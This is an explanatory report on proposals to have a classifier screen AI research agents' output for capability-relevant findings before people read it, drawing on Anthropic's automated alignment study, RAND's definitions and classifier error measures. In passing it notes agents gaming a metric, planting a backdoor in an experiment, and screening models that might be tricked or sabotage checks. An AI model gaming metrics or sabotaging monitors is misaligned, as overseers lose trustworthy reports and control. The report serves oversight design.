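# Automated Flagging of Capability-Relevant Findings in AI Safety Research

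## Why safety research outputs would be sorted before people read them

Automated flagging of capability-relevant findings is a proposed safeguard for laboratories that use AI to do AI safety research, which looks for ways to make AI systems honest, controllable and hard to misuse. Laboratories now give parts of that work to research agents, which are AI systems that propose, run and report experiments with little human help. An agent looking for a safety fix can find a faster way to train a model, or a way to make an existing model more capable. Such findings are capability-relevant because they would help someone build, train or run a more capable AI system, whatever the purpose of the experiment. Under the proposal, another model, the classifier, reads the agents' output before people do and sends anything that looks capability-relevant to a small group of cleared reviewers.

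### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In August 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released one of the fullest public accounts of such agents, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The researchers built agents on Claude Opus 4.8 and had them try to repair ten alignment failures in small open models. Alignment failures are ways a model behaves against the intentions of its developers or users, such as deception and sycophancy, where a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief.

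For each failure, four "librarian" agents searched the web and wrote a shared survey of known methods. Five researcher agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each researcher picked a method, wrote it up, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on a single GPU and sent the trained model to a separate evaluator. The researcher then read the other agents' results and tried again.

The evaluator measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed. A model that rises from 0.5 to 0.8 on a benchmark where 1 is perfect has closed (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 60% of the gap. A method's overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five benchmarks, so a method that left any one benchmark unimproved scored zero. The best methods closed between 26% of the gap for sycophancy and 96% for reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in its scoring.

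The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly damaged general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following, but the check was coarse enough to let through drops of up to 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following fell on all ten failures, by about 10 points or more on five. The first version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, described general capability as preserved. The revision describes it as "largely" preserved and drops "reliably" from the title.

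Before training, the agent writes a mini-paper with the reasoning behind the method, the loss function, the data and the settings. After training, each attempt also leaves the trained weights, the scores, a forum post with a snapshot of the code, and a transcript of the agent's work and reasoning. Any of these research outputs could contain a capability-relevant finding. Chen and colleagues count 1,601 methods over all their runs, and the main run on each failure produced between 44 and 221.

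The team also asked 28 people for ideas, all of whom had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The team implemented every idea, trained the model on it with three random seeds and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. On all seven failures, the best agent method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. According to Anthropic's announcement, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception on average over several runs, compared with 20% for the average human proposal.

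The comparison is tilted in the agents' favour, because the people could not revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. Chen and colleagues treat it as evidence for a division of labour in which agents search and people refine. Another of their results is more relevant to sorting: 30 searches that began from a human idea reached similar scores to 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. If agents can do without a human starting point, fewer experiments will be planned by a person who has thought in advance about what they might find.

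The last experiment was closer to how a laboratory might use such agents on its own products. Claude Sonnet 5, the weaker model, had to fix all ten failures at once in an early checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) of Claude Opus 4.8. It tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one closed 65% of the gap on Petri, an automated audit in which one model probes another in conversation. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closes 72%. The best solution used just over 2,000 training examples according to the announcement, or about 2,400 according to the paper, all from simple templates or public datasets. By comparison, Tülu 3, an openly documented training pipeline, used roughly 300,000 preference pairs. The agent optimised against the same audit used to score it, and the audit covered only these ten failures, so the result does not show that a few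 thousand examples can replace a full alignment programme.

### Why safety work and capability work share methods

Anthropic describes the winning recipe as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. This is a safety result, but it is also a claim about how efficiently a developer can change a large model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues did not test whether a similar recipe would improve a capability such as programming, but a developer could try it in a few days.

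Safety research overlaps with capability research because both use the same tools. To make a model less sycophantic or less inclined to seek power, a researcher changes its weights or internal activations until it answers differently, and the techniques for doing that can be used for purposes other than safety. Of the agents' methods for reducing power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one of two answers. Developers use the same technique to make models more helpful. Safety researchers also have to preserve a model's other abilities while they change its behaviour, which leads them to general questions about training. One agent working on sycophancy added to the shared survey a recipe for stopping a model from forgetting old skills as it learns new behaviour, which is useful to anyone who fine-tunes models. That recipe came from published papers, so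 restricting it would have protected nothing.

Older cases are less clear-cut. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as alignment work and later helped make chatbots commercially useful. Safety researchers still disagree about whether it was really safety research. In 2023 a Stanford group released Hyena, an architecture meant to handle much longer texts than the standard transformer with less computation. The group credited progress in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of safety research that studies what happens inside a network. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) raises the general concern that some alignment efforts may advance capabilities more than they advance safeguards.

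Automation makes the problem worse because the same agent can do both safety and capabilities research. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) makes this point about automated researchers in general and recommends that safety teams write their research agendas before the agents become available. An agenda determines what the agents look for, but has less influence over what else they find along the way.

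### Sorting by hand

People in the field call a finding of this kind an infohazard, short for information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines the term as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. This definition covers both a leaked password and a recipe for a pathogen. AI laboratories use the word more narrowly, for knowledge that would speed up the development of powerful AI.

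Anthropic judges case by case whether to publish its research, weighing the expected benefit to safety against the risk of accelerating capabilities. It does not treat any research area as safe to publish across the board. Difficult cases go to a formal infohazard review. The company has not published its criteria, saying that it would not be responsible to discuss them in detail, so outsiders cannot tell how often the review leads Anthropic to withhold something.

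Conjecture, an alignment company, wrote its *Internal Infohazard Policy* expecting that some of its employees would find ways to increase the capabilities of AI systems while investigating alignment. The policy classes code, techniques and specific theories that make networks train faster as presumptive infohazards. It also covers the fact that Conjecture uses, or is interested in, a known technique for this purpose, since revealing that would draw attention to the technique.

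Each project at Conjecture is secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project and only named groups about a private one, while anyone may know about a public one. When a project starts, its leader and an "infohazard coordinator" discuss what it covers and who needs to know, then agree on a level. Any new project that could conceivably lead to capability progress should start as secret. Every member and the coordinator must agree before a secret project becomes private. Every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must agree before a private project becomes public.

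Such strictness is needed because a leak becomes more likely as more people know a secret. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, and they act independently, the chance that all 30 do so is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. At 99% reliability the chance is 74%, and at 90% it is only 4%. The order of reading matters for the same reason, since a review held after the whole team has read a result can still prevent publication, but more people already know the result.

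Conjecture acknowledges that withholding any finding means losing some of the benefits of sharing it. Sharing information makes people better at alignment research, prevents duplicate work and lets colleagues check one another's work.

### Where hand sorting strains

Conjecture's procedure depends on a person understanding the project and on the project staying roughly the same after it is assigned a level. Research agents make both conditions less likely to hold.

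The most obvious difficulty is volume. Arcadia Impact reports in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* that in its own experiments, four to six Claude agents working for about 16 hours submit a couple of hundred pull requests, or about one every five minutes, each containing a hypothesis and a result. A laboratory can also add agents much more cheaply than it can add readers. In the Anthropic study, an agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150.

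Researchers can also misunderstand the output they do read. The language of Arcadia's agents drifted during a run until one wrote of a "meta-alone non-contrastive mb-meta-s0" data point. A researcher who knew the task well judged one run a success and missed that an agent had spent part of it gaming the metric. The same researcher thought another run was worthless, but later checks found stretches of real work in it. Arcadia suspects that researchers ask their AI tools to look in the logs for what they already expect to find. If so, safety researchers are likely to miss capability-relevant findings, because they are not usually looking for them. The evidence is thin, since it comes from three case studies by one team and concerns cheating and quality of work. But a reader who misjudges what a run achieved will probably also misjudge what else it found.

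The agents also change course. In one Arcadia run, they had to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for certain behaviour, that would survive further training. They reached the metric's ceiling almost at once, so they wrote harder metrics and worked towards those. Roughly the same thing happened when the team repeated the run with one agent fewer. A level fixed at the start of such a project would be based on a plan the agents had since abandoned.

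The similar course of the repeat run is also a reason not to withhold findings. If independent runs converge on the same strategies, another laboratory with similar agents may soon discover what the first one withheld, so withholding a finding would delay its spread less than it would have with human researchers.

This matters mainly if agents come to do a large share of safety research. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine a programme in which humans gradually automate the work and hand over primary responsibility once agents outperform them at all relevant alignment tasks. They warn that this could produce badly misleading evidence of safety even if no agent tries to sabotage the work. As the handover proceeds, people will first see more of the findings only after the work is complete.

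### The proposal

Automated flagging would put a machine reader at the point where the output first leaves the agents. It has four steps.

1. **Collect.** Software gathers every research output: logs, code changes, configurations, measurements, trained models and write-ups.
2. **Score.** The classifier, which may be one model or a chain of filters and models, gives each output a score for capability relevance.
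3. **Route.** Outputs below a threshold go to the research team as usual. Those above it go to a separate queue.
4. **Review.** A small cleared group reads the queue before anyone else does and decides what happens to each item. This is restricted review.

No single paper describes these steps as a system for use inside a laboratory. The idea combines infohazard review, which people already do by hand, with the newer practice of having one model monitor another's work. The closest published proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways governments could check that a country or company is keeping to such a halt. In one, an AI would screen all code at high-risk organisations, and possibly experiment logs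 and research documents, for signs of prohibited research. It would report only information relevant to compliance, so that inspectors don't see proprietary details, and would refer cases to people only when needed.

Scher's system would work much like the four steps, but for a different purpose. It would look for research that a treaty forbids and would have to convince a distrustful foreign government. A laboratory sorting its own safety research would be dealing with legitimate work, and would want to control who reads the by-products. Scher also leaves open which research should count as restricted, so the proposal contains no scoring standard that a laboratory could borrow. The proposal includes no test of the system, but it does list ways the system could fail: someone might trick the screening model, the model might sabotage the check, or it might lack the skill to do the screening.

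*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which followed a two-day workshop with 20 participants, recommends four safeguards for when AI agents do much of AI development. Developers should understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, detect agents that misuse computing power, tell their governments quickly about potentially catastrophic risks, and secure critical AI software against theft. None of these safeguards sorts findings by capability relevance. The security measures come closest, but they protect the software as a whole and don't single out risky results for separate handling.

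Automated flagging makes one of the recommendations harder to follow. Clymer and colleagues want developers to understand the safety evidence themselves, and not to let AI systems assess it without a compelling reason to trust those systems. A flagging classifier screens results before people read them and withholds some from most of the staff. A laboratory that adopted both the recommendation and automated flagging would need reviewers who could assess a withheld result's value as safety evidence as well as its risk.

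As of December 2026, there is no published system that sorts the output of AI research agents by capability relevance, and no benchmark that measures how well a model could do it. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes a related system, a classifier built on a large language model that reads the logs and code of automated "AI scientists" to find methodological faults, many of which may not show in the finished paper. Chen and colleagues had models read every method's code before training and every transcript afterwards to catch rule-breaking. Both examples suggest that collecting the material to be sorted is feasible, at least for agents that work inside a controlled harness. Neither study addresses how accurately a model can pick out capability-relevant findings.

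Collection also cannot cover everything, because techniques and design know-how, which RAND calls algorithmic insights, exist in conversations and people's memories as well as in code and documents.

### Counting a classifier's errors

Judging such a system requires a few standard measures. To illustrate them with invented counts, suppose agents produce 1,000 outputs, 20 of which are capability-relevant, and the classifier flags 60.

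| | Capability-relevant | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 935 | 940 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The classifier missed 5 relevant outputs (false negatives) and flagged 45 harmless ones (false positives). Recall is the share of relevant outputs that it flagged, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are relevant, here 15 of 60, or 25%. The base rate is the share of all outputs that are relevant, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%.

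Overall accuracy is a poor guide when the base rate is this low. A classifier that flagged nothing would be correct on 980 of every 1,000 outputs but have a recall of zero. The two kinds of error also have different consequences. A false positive takes up a reviewer's time and delays a safety result, while a false negative lets a capability-relevant finding reach ordinary readers, and nobody can withdraw it once it has spread.

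Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If only 2 in 1,000 outputs were relevant and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, it would still flag about 46 harmless outputs, along with one or two relevant ones. Precision would drop from 25% to about 3%. Nobody has published a base rate for the output of safety research agents. It may well be low, because the agents in the Anthropic study mostly converged on methods already prominent in the literature. A known method reveals little, although a new combination of known parts can still be worth protecting.

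Reviewers can calculate precision as they work because they read every flagged output. Calculating recall also requires knowing how many of the 940 unflagged outputs are relevant, but the people who receive those outputs read them for other purposes.

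## Which findings count as capability-relevant

A classifier's owner needs a written definition of what it should catch, one that the classifier, the cleared reviewers and any auditors can all apply. Without it, nobody can say that the classifier missed something. RAND, an American policy research organisation, has published a detailed candidate definition.

### RAND's definition

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, define algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, whether in efficiency, performance, ease of deployment or some similar desirable feature. They sort them into three groups:

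- Training insights change how developers build a model or what they train it on. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, is one example. A new way of cleaning training data at scale is another.
- Post-training insights improve a model after its main training run, usually at low cost. Examples are reinforcement learning from human feedback and low-rank adaptation, which fine-tunes a model by learning small updates to its weights.
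- Inference and deployment insights make a finished model cheaper, faster or better at its work. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts text and a larger one checks it. Prompting methods also belong here, such as asking a model to reason step by step before it answers.

The groups overlap. For instance, RAND lists step-by-step prompting under both post-training and inference. But a classifier doesn't have to assign an output to a single group, because an output that fits any of them is a candidate for flagging.

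The definition leaves out computing power, model weights, raw datasets and public machine-learning knowledge, unless a company has built that knowledge into a proprietary implementation. Excluding raw datasets makes it harder for a laboratory to sort agents' output, because RAND counts some curated collections of text as insights, and a dataset that an agent has filtered could be classified either way. The classification matters because better data may explain most of the progress that people usually credit to algorithms, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

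The phrase about desirable features is a larger problem. Honesty is a desirable feature, so the definition, read literally, counts any alignment method that works as an algorithmic insight, and a classifier following it would flag most of what a successful safety agent produces. This is not a problem for RAND, whose subject is how to stop theft and leaks, but a laboratory sorting its own safety research needs a narrower test, such as whether the finding improves anything besides the safety behaviour under study.

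RAND also describes four properties that affect how easily an insight leaks and two that affect how much it is worth to someone who obtains it. A classifier that reads experiment logs can judge only some of these six properties.

| Property | What it means | Can a log show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity and size | How much someone would have to copy or remember | Mostly, from the length of the code change or write-up |
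| Access | How many people need the insight for their work | No, because it depends on staffing |
| Medium and location | Whether it exists in code, documents, weights or people's memories | Partly, because a log shows files but not conversations |
| Observability | Whether outsiders could infer it from the finished product | Rarely |
| Transferability | Whether it works on other models, hardware or tasks | Only if the agent tried it on them |
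| Shelf life | How long it will stay useful and unknown to others | No, although a literature search helps |

A finding's value is the hardest thing to judge from logs, and its size is a poor proxy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to protect. For example, the transformer's attention mechanism is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

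RAND takes no position on which insights a laboratory should protect. It says the answer depends on whether an insight could enable harmful capabilities, how likely others are to discover it independently, who the competitors are, and how fast AI development should go. People disagree about how fast it should go, and a classifier can't settle any of these four questions from a log.

The classifier's owner has to write instructions that specify how large a gain must be to count, and over which existing method, whether a new combination of published parts counts, and how to handle unclear cases. The owner also has to decide whose use of a finding is a concern, because a training recipe is of little use to someone without the computing power to run it, while almost anyone can use a prompt.

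### Putting a gain in numbers

A fairly standard way to measure the size of an efficiency gain is to express it as equivalent compute. Suppose a laboratory's usual method needs 900 GPU-hours to reach a certain score and a new method reaches the same score in 300. The gain is 3, because the new method needs one third of the compute. In general, if the old method needs compute C and the new one needs C/f for the same performance, the gain is f. The measure also works for running a finished model, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls one model more efficient than another if it reaches the same performance with less training or inference compute.

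Whether a gain of 3 is large depends on how fast the field is already moving. If the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of r each year, a gain of g equals ln g / ln r years of ordinary progress. RAND cites an estimate that the required compute halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, r is about 2.8, and a gain of 3 would equal roughly 13 months of progress.

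That estimate stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a newer one by pooling four earlier estimates, one for running models and three for training them. The pooled rate is about 2.5 times a year, or a halving every nine months, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 7.5 times a year.

Other estimates vary even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) bases its estimate on the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports a 2025 estimate for modern models. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds data and model size fixed and gets a low figure. The highest estimate is in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the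 least training compute any model has used to reach a given level of capability.

| Source | What it covers | Gain per year | What a gain of 3 is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Training, with data and model size fixed | 1.6 | 28 months |
| Tadepalli | Running and training models, pooled | 2.5 | 14 months |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | Training language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 13 months |
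| *The Price of Progress* | Running open models | 3 | 12 months |
| *From AGI to ASI* | Modern models | 6 | 7 months |
| MIRI | Least training compute for a given capability | 60 | 3 months |

The same trick could thus be worth three months of progress or more than two years. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things and partly because the data are poor. It is safer to set a flagging threshold in equivalent compute, which an experiment can measure, than in months of progress.

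A threshold on equivalent compute would miss some useful findings. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) points out that FlashAttention, a faster way of computing a transformer's attention step, saves time and energy without reducing the number of arithmetic operations. The threshold would also miss methods for teaching a model to follow instructions, which make it far more useful but don't make its initial training more efficient.

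### Why small experiments mislead

Research agents mostly work on small models so they can try more ideas. Anthropic used models with 2 to 7 billion parameters in its main experiments, then tried the best methods on models up to 4.7 times larger. A gain measured at these scales may be quite different in a frontier training run.

A method's advantage may grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time, using models of at most 29 million parameters. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy text-prediction target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the trend to 2023 training budgets gives a gain of about 350 times. The extrapolation is long and sensitive to the fitted slope, but the direction is clear. Tests on tiny models alone would have badly underestimated the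 transformer's advantage.

Most of the other changes Gundlach and colleagues tested, such as newer activation functions, normalisation and position encodings, each gave a gain below 2 that stayed about the same as the models grew. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes in its main analysis that the gains from all algorithmic progress are independent of scale. However, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the progress they could account for, measured logarithmically, to two changes whose gains depend on scale.

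A gain can also vanish as training budgets grow. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data. Within the range they had tested, the rule was about as good as its replacement, known as Chinchilla scaling, but following it wasted more and more compute at larger budgets. Later work traced the rule's errors partly to the small models used to derive it.

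Some gains come from comparison with a badly tuned baseline. Researchers long thought that Adam, a popular method for updating a network's weights, was far better for transformers than the simpler stochastic gradient descent, but a 2025 study found only a small gap once the simpler method had the right settings. Gains from different changes also overlap. Multiplying the separate gains in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments gives 21.7x, but the changes together produced only 7.9x. A classifier that scores each change separately will therefore tend to overstate their combined gain.

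For these reasons, a single number from a small run is weak evidence either way. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods hurt small models but help large ones. A gain that rises steadily over three model sizes deserves more attention than a larger gain at one size. A new architecture or scaling rule may deserve review even if its first result is disappointing.

### A draft rubric

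Safety researchers have tried to write such criteria before. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) offers a checklist for authors to fill in about their own papers. One question is whether the work improves or facilitates research towards a long list of general goals. The list includes efficiency, reasoning and planning, but also classification, helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions, so the answer would be yes for a great deal of safety work. The checklist is meant for judging whether a paper helps safety more than it helps capabilities. A flagging classifier has a narrower purpose, because a finding can be good for safety on balance and still be something that should be shown to only a few people at first.

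A rubric for research agents' output could start with four questions:

1. Does the output contain something another person could reuse, such as a technique, a setting, a prompt or a dataset?
2. Would reusing it make a model more capable, or cheaper to train or run, at anything beyond the safety behaviour under study?
3. Is the gain over the laboratory's current best method at least 1.2 in equivalent compute, or likely to grow with scale?
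4. Is any essential part of it unpublished?

An output is relevant if the answers to all four questions are yes, and not relevant if any answer is a clear no. Otherwise it is uncertain. Relevant and uncertain outputs both go to restricted review. The threshold of 1.2 is a starting point, which at Tadepalli's pooled rate corresponds to a little over two months of ordinary progress. A laboratory with few reviewers might set it higher.

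The basic method of learning from human feedback has been public for years, so it fails the fourth question. But if an agent found an unpublished version that earned the same user ratings with half the compute, that version would be relevant because it is reusable, has a gain of 2, and would let developers improve almost any chatbot with less compute.

Careful readers could still disagree about the second question. Some might argue that the model knows no more than before and is only better at doing what people want, while others would count it as more capable because people can get more work out of it. RAND takes the latter view, listing the method among techniques that significantly enhance a model's capabilities. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on learning from human feedback, similarly acknowledges in its completed checklist that better reward modelling, which predicts people's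 ratings, may lead to further capability gains in leading systems, although it gives safety as the motive.

The recipe from Anthropic's study, which uses about 2,000 training examples, is harder to label. Anyone could reuse it, but nobody has reported whether it improves anything besides alignment. Its gain is also unclear, because the 15,000-fold efficiency that Anthropic reports appears to compare numbers of training examples, not compute. Equivalent compute is also defined only for equal performance, and the recipe did worse than the released model on the alignment audit.

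A reader could argue that the result should be let through because examples of honest behaviour won't teach a model to program. The general idea is also public, since RAND's examples include small, curated datasets that greatly improve reliability in one domain. A case for restricting the result would rest on how the agent found its training examples. Chen and colleagues allowed the agent to change only the training data, and the same loop of writing a small dataset, training on it and checking the score might work for programming. Anthropic published the result, and restricted review might well have led to the same decision.

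The last case is a better prompt for a dangerous-capability test, which measures whether a model could help with something like a cyberattack. Suppose an agent raises a model's score from 30% to 45% by explaining the test's tools and answer format more clearly. The model had been losing points for badly formatted answers, and the prompt is useless outside that test, so the finding is not capability-relevant. If the prompt had instead introduced a new way of planning and checking work that also raised scores on unrelated tasks, it would be an elicitation method, and the finding would be capability-relevant. A log that records only the prompt and the two scores may not show whether the improvement is specific to the test, and the agent would have to run the prompt on other tasks to find out.

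Researchers disagree partly on principle about which findings count. RAND treats prompting methods as algorithmic insights because they can improve a model without retraining and small teams can apply them to public models. By contrast, *Representation Engineering* (2023), which steers models by adjusting their internal activity, argues in its checklist answers that steering a fixed model doesn't broadly improve general capabilities. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) notes that the worry about advancing capabilities applies to all research focused on evaluation. If that worry were enough for a flag, the classifier would have to send every evaluation result to review.

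The rubric also doesn't cover findings that are dangerous to share but add nothing to a model's general ability. A prompt that makes a model explain how to build a weapon might be one. A laboratory would need a separate rule for such findings, because including them in the definition of capability relevance would make both categories less clear.

### How the definition changes the measured error

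A definition also determines how accurate a classifier appears to be. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* when they measured how often scientists had used AI in their earlier papers. They used an existing classifier that reads titles and abstracts, and checked it by having Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, label papers too. Gemini labeled only 80% of the classifier's AI-related papers as AI-related.

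The team found that a difference in definition was the main cause of disagreement in the other 20%. Gemini counted a paper only if it used AI as a tool, while the first classifier also counted papers about AI, such as one on how society should regulate it. Bao and colleagues kept the broader definition because they wanted to know about scientists' attitudes to AI, which studying AI could shape as much as using it. They don't report how many disagreements had this cause, so we can't tell how much of the 20% came from the definitions and how much from mistakes. The first classifier also made mistakes, scoring about 0.875 out of 1 against expert labels on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall.

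The two methods still agreed on 98.8% of papers overall. If Gemini missed a fifth of the AI-related papers, the 1.2% disagreement means that AI-related papers made up at most 6% of the total. Almost all the agreement was on papers unrelated to AI, so the overall figure is a poor measure of agreement on AI-related papers, just as overall accuracy is a poor measure when relevant findings are rare.

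Changing which findings count as relevant can change a classifier's recall and precision even if the classifier and the outputs stay the same. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 outputs, the classifier flagged 60, including 15 of the 20 relevant ones, so its recall was 75% and its precision 25%. Suppose the owner then decides that elicitation methods count, and that 20 of the outputs previously called harmless are elicitation methods, 5 of them already flagged. There are now 40 relevant outputs, 20 of them flagged, so recall drops to 50% and precision rises to 33%.

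One response is to have people settle the definition before building a classifier. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research trends, did this for the term "AI safety research". It defines the term as work focused on ensuring that AI systems perform their intended functions, with minimal adverse side effects, in real-world conditions. Staff labelled papers using a draft definition and revised it over several rounds, and ETO then trained a classifier on their labels. The final definition lists topics that normally count, such as robustness and explainability, and topics that normally don't. A new training algorithm or a design that needs less training data probably doesn't count, because it improves AI systems in general.

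A laboratory could copy this procedure, but it could not simply reverse the definition and flag whatever isn't safety research, because a safety paper can also contain a training trick. ETO classifies a paper by its main subject, while a capability-relevant finding may be one line in the log of an experiment about something else. ETO also tells its labellers to leave out papers whose subject or relevance is unclear. That suits a database meant to show trends, where a few missing papers do little harm. A flagging classifier should instead flag unclear cases, because missing a finding does more harm than flagging one wrongly.

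Other researchers define safety research differently. *Whose Safety?* (2026) used a language model to sort papers from AI conferences and compared the results with an independent classification of overlapping venues. The two agreed closely on ethics papers, but *Whose Safety?* had a narrower safety category because the other classification, like ETO's, included robustness and explainability. The paper treats the scope of safety as a choice of definition, so neither count is wrong.

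Even a shared definition won't remove every disagreement. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), several people rated the same 225 prompts for harm, mostly cases that a strong safety classifier had got wrong. Their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.55 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The prompts were chosen for their difficulty and weren't research findings, so agreement on ordinary logs could be higher. But the outputs most worth arguing about will also be difficult. If two trained readers label a test set separately and record the reason for each disagreement, the laboratory can tell which of the classifier's apparent errors come from misreading and which come from an unclear rule. It can fix the errors that come from an unclear rule by rewriting the rule, without changing the model.

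## How a classifier reads a research output and scores it

Once a laboratory has a written rule, a classifier has to apply it to large numbers of logs, code changes and write-ups. The closest published system screens biology papers. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) searched bioRxiv, a server where biologists post work before peer review, for dual-use research, meaning legitimate work that someone could also use to cause harm. They wanted to measure how much of this research is openly available, and they withheld nothing. Most parts of their system would still have a counterpart in a flagging system for AI research, which could have six stages.

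| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | All files from the agents | Bundles to score one at a time | A finding is split between bundles or buried in a long one |
| First filter | Every bundle | The bundles worth a closer reading | A finding shows none of the expected signs |
| Scoring | A bundle and the rubric | A score and a reason for each question | The model misreads the bundle or trusts its write-up |
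| Repetition | The same bundle again | Several scores, combined into one | The model repeats its mistake |
| Threshold | The combined score | A flag or no flag | The cutoff no longer fits after a change of model or instructions |
| Route | The flag | Delivery to the team or to cleared reviewers | An unscored item goes to the team |

### Choosing what to score

Sharma and colleagues scored one title and abstract at a time. Agents' output has no such natural unit, so a laboratory could score a log line, a training run or a whole project. A reader can't interpret a line recording that a training step took 0.41 seconds without knowing how long a step usually takes. The full record of a project would include that information, but also thousands of irrelevant lines, and a flag on the project would hold back all of them.

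A long document may contain only a little relevant material. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a study of removing unwanted material from training data, suggests that models can learn a capability from short stretches of text. A filter that removes whole documents to catch those stretches also discards a lot of harmless text.

One remedy is to score long documents in pieces. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) when they filtered weapons-related biology out of a language model's training data. Their classifier flagged a document if any chunk scored above a threshold. This catches a short passage in a long document, but it also gives long documents more chances to be flagged. If each harmless chunk had a 1% chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless log of 50 chunks would have about a 40% chance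 of being flagged (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

The instructions also have to match the unit being scored. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had a language model look for defects in scientific code, one step of a larger problem at a time. When the instructions opened with the whole problem, the model flagged 87.7% of the defective steps over eight readings, but also 68.7% of the correct ones. Some of its objections were that a single step did not solve the whole problem. Dong then rewrote the instructions to focus on the individual step and left the code unchanged. The model flagged fewer correct steps (36.0%), but also fewer defective ones (72.8%).

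For research agents, a single run is probably the best unit to start with. Each run's bundle would contain the configuration, code change, measurements, baseline and write-up. The laboratory would also need an occasional pass over the whole project, because no single run can show a gain that grows over three model sizes.

A classifier should read the logs and code as well as the paper. The classifier in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* looked for four kinds of methodological fault in AI-written research, using test sets in which half the projects had the fault. When it read only the paper, it detected 47% of the faults and wrongly flagged 44% of the sound projects, which is close to guessing. When it also read the logs and code, it detected 78% and wrongly flagged 30%. The test covered methodological faults rather than capability-relevant findings, and the researchers planted some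 of the faults themselves. Logs and code would probably help with capability-relevant findings too, because there is little reason for an agent's write-up of a safety result to mention that training also ran faster.

### The cheap first filter

Sharma and colleagues started with 52,713 English-language preprints from 2024 and 2025. A program searched the titles and abstracts for the names of dangerous pathogens and toxins, along with technical protocols and policy terms. The terms came from the US government's 2024 policy on high-risk biological research and from the control list of the Australia Group, a group of countries that coordinates export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. The filter kept 2,361 preprints, or 4.5%.

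O'Brien and colleagues used the same approach on about 410 million documents. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on potentially dangerous biology, and pruning left a list of 6,178 terms. Only 8.4% of the documents contained two or more of them. In the two-stage version of the system, those documents went on to a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled examples. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main model.

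On a test set made from scientific papers, the word list had a recall of 98.0% and a precision of 58.3%. When the team added web pages to the test, precision fell to 44.0% and recall rose slightly to 98.2%. The added pages all came from documents that the word list had already flagged, so the test does not measure how well the list finds relevant web pages that use other words.

AI research has no official list of dangerous items to match. A new training method has no name yet, and words like "faster" and "loss" appear in almost every training log. Agents also make up vocabulary, as Arcadia's did. A first filter for AI research would have to look for events rather than terms. It could forward any run that improved a benchmark unrelated to the safety behaviour under study, used less time or memory per training step than usual, or changed the code for the optimiser, the architecture or data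 selection. Nobody has published a test of such a filter.

Many laboratories could do without a low-compute filter ahead of the language model. O'Brien and colleagues needed one because they had hundreds of millions of documents. Anthropic's agents produced only 1,601 methods, and models already read the code and transcript of each. At that volume, a language model can score everything, so no finding drops out before the model reads it. A filter becomes more useful if the laboratory splits raw logs into many small pieces.

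### Scoring against a rubric

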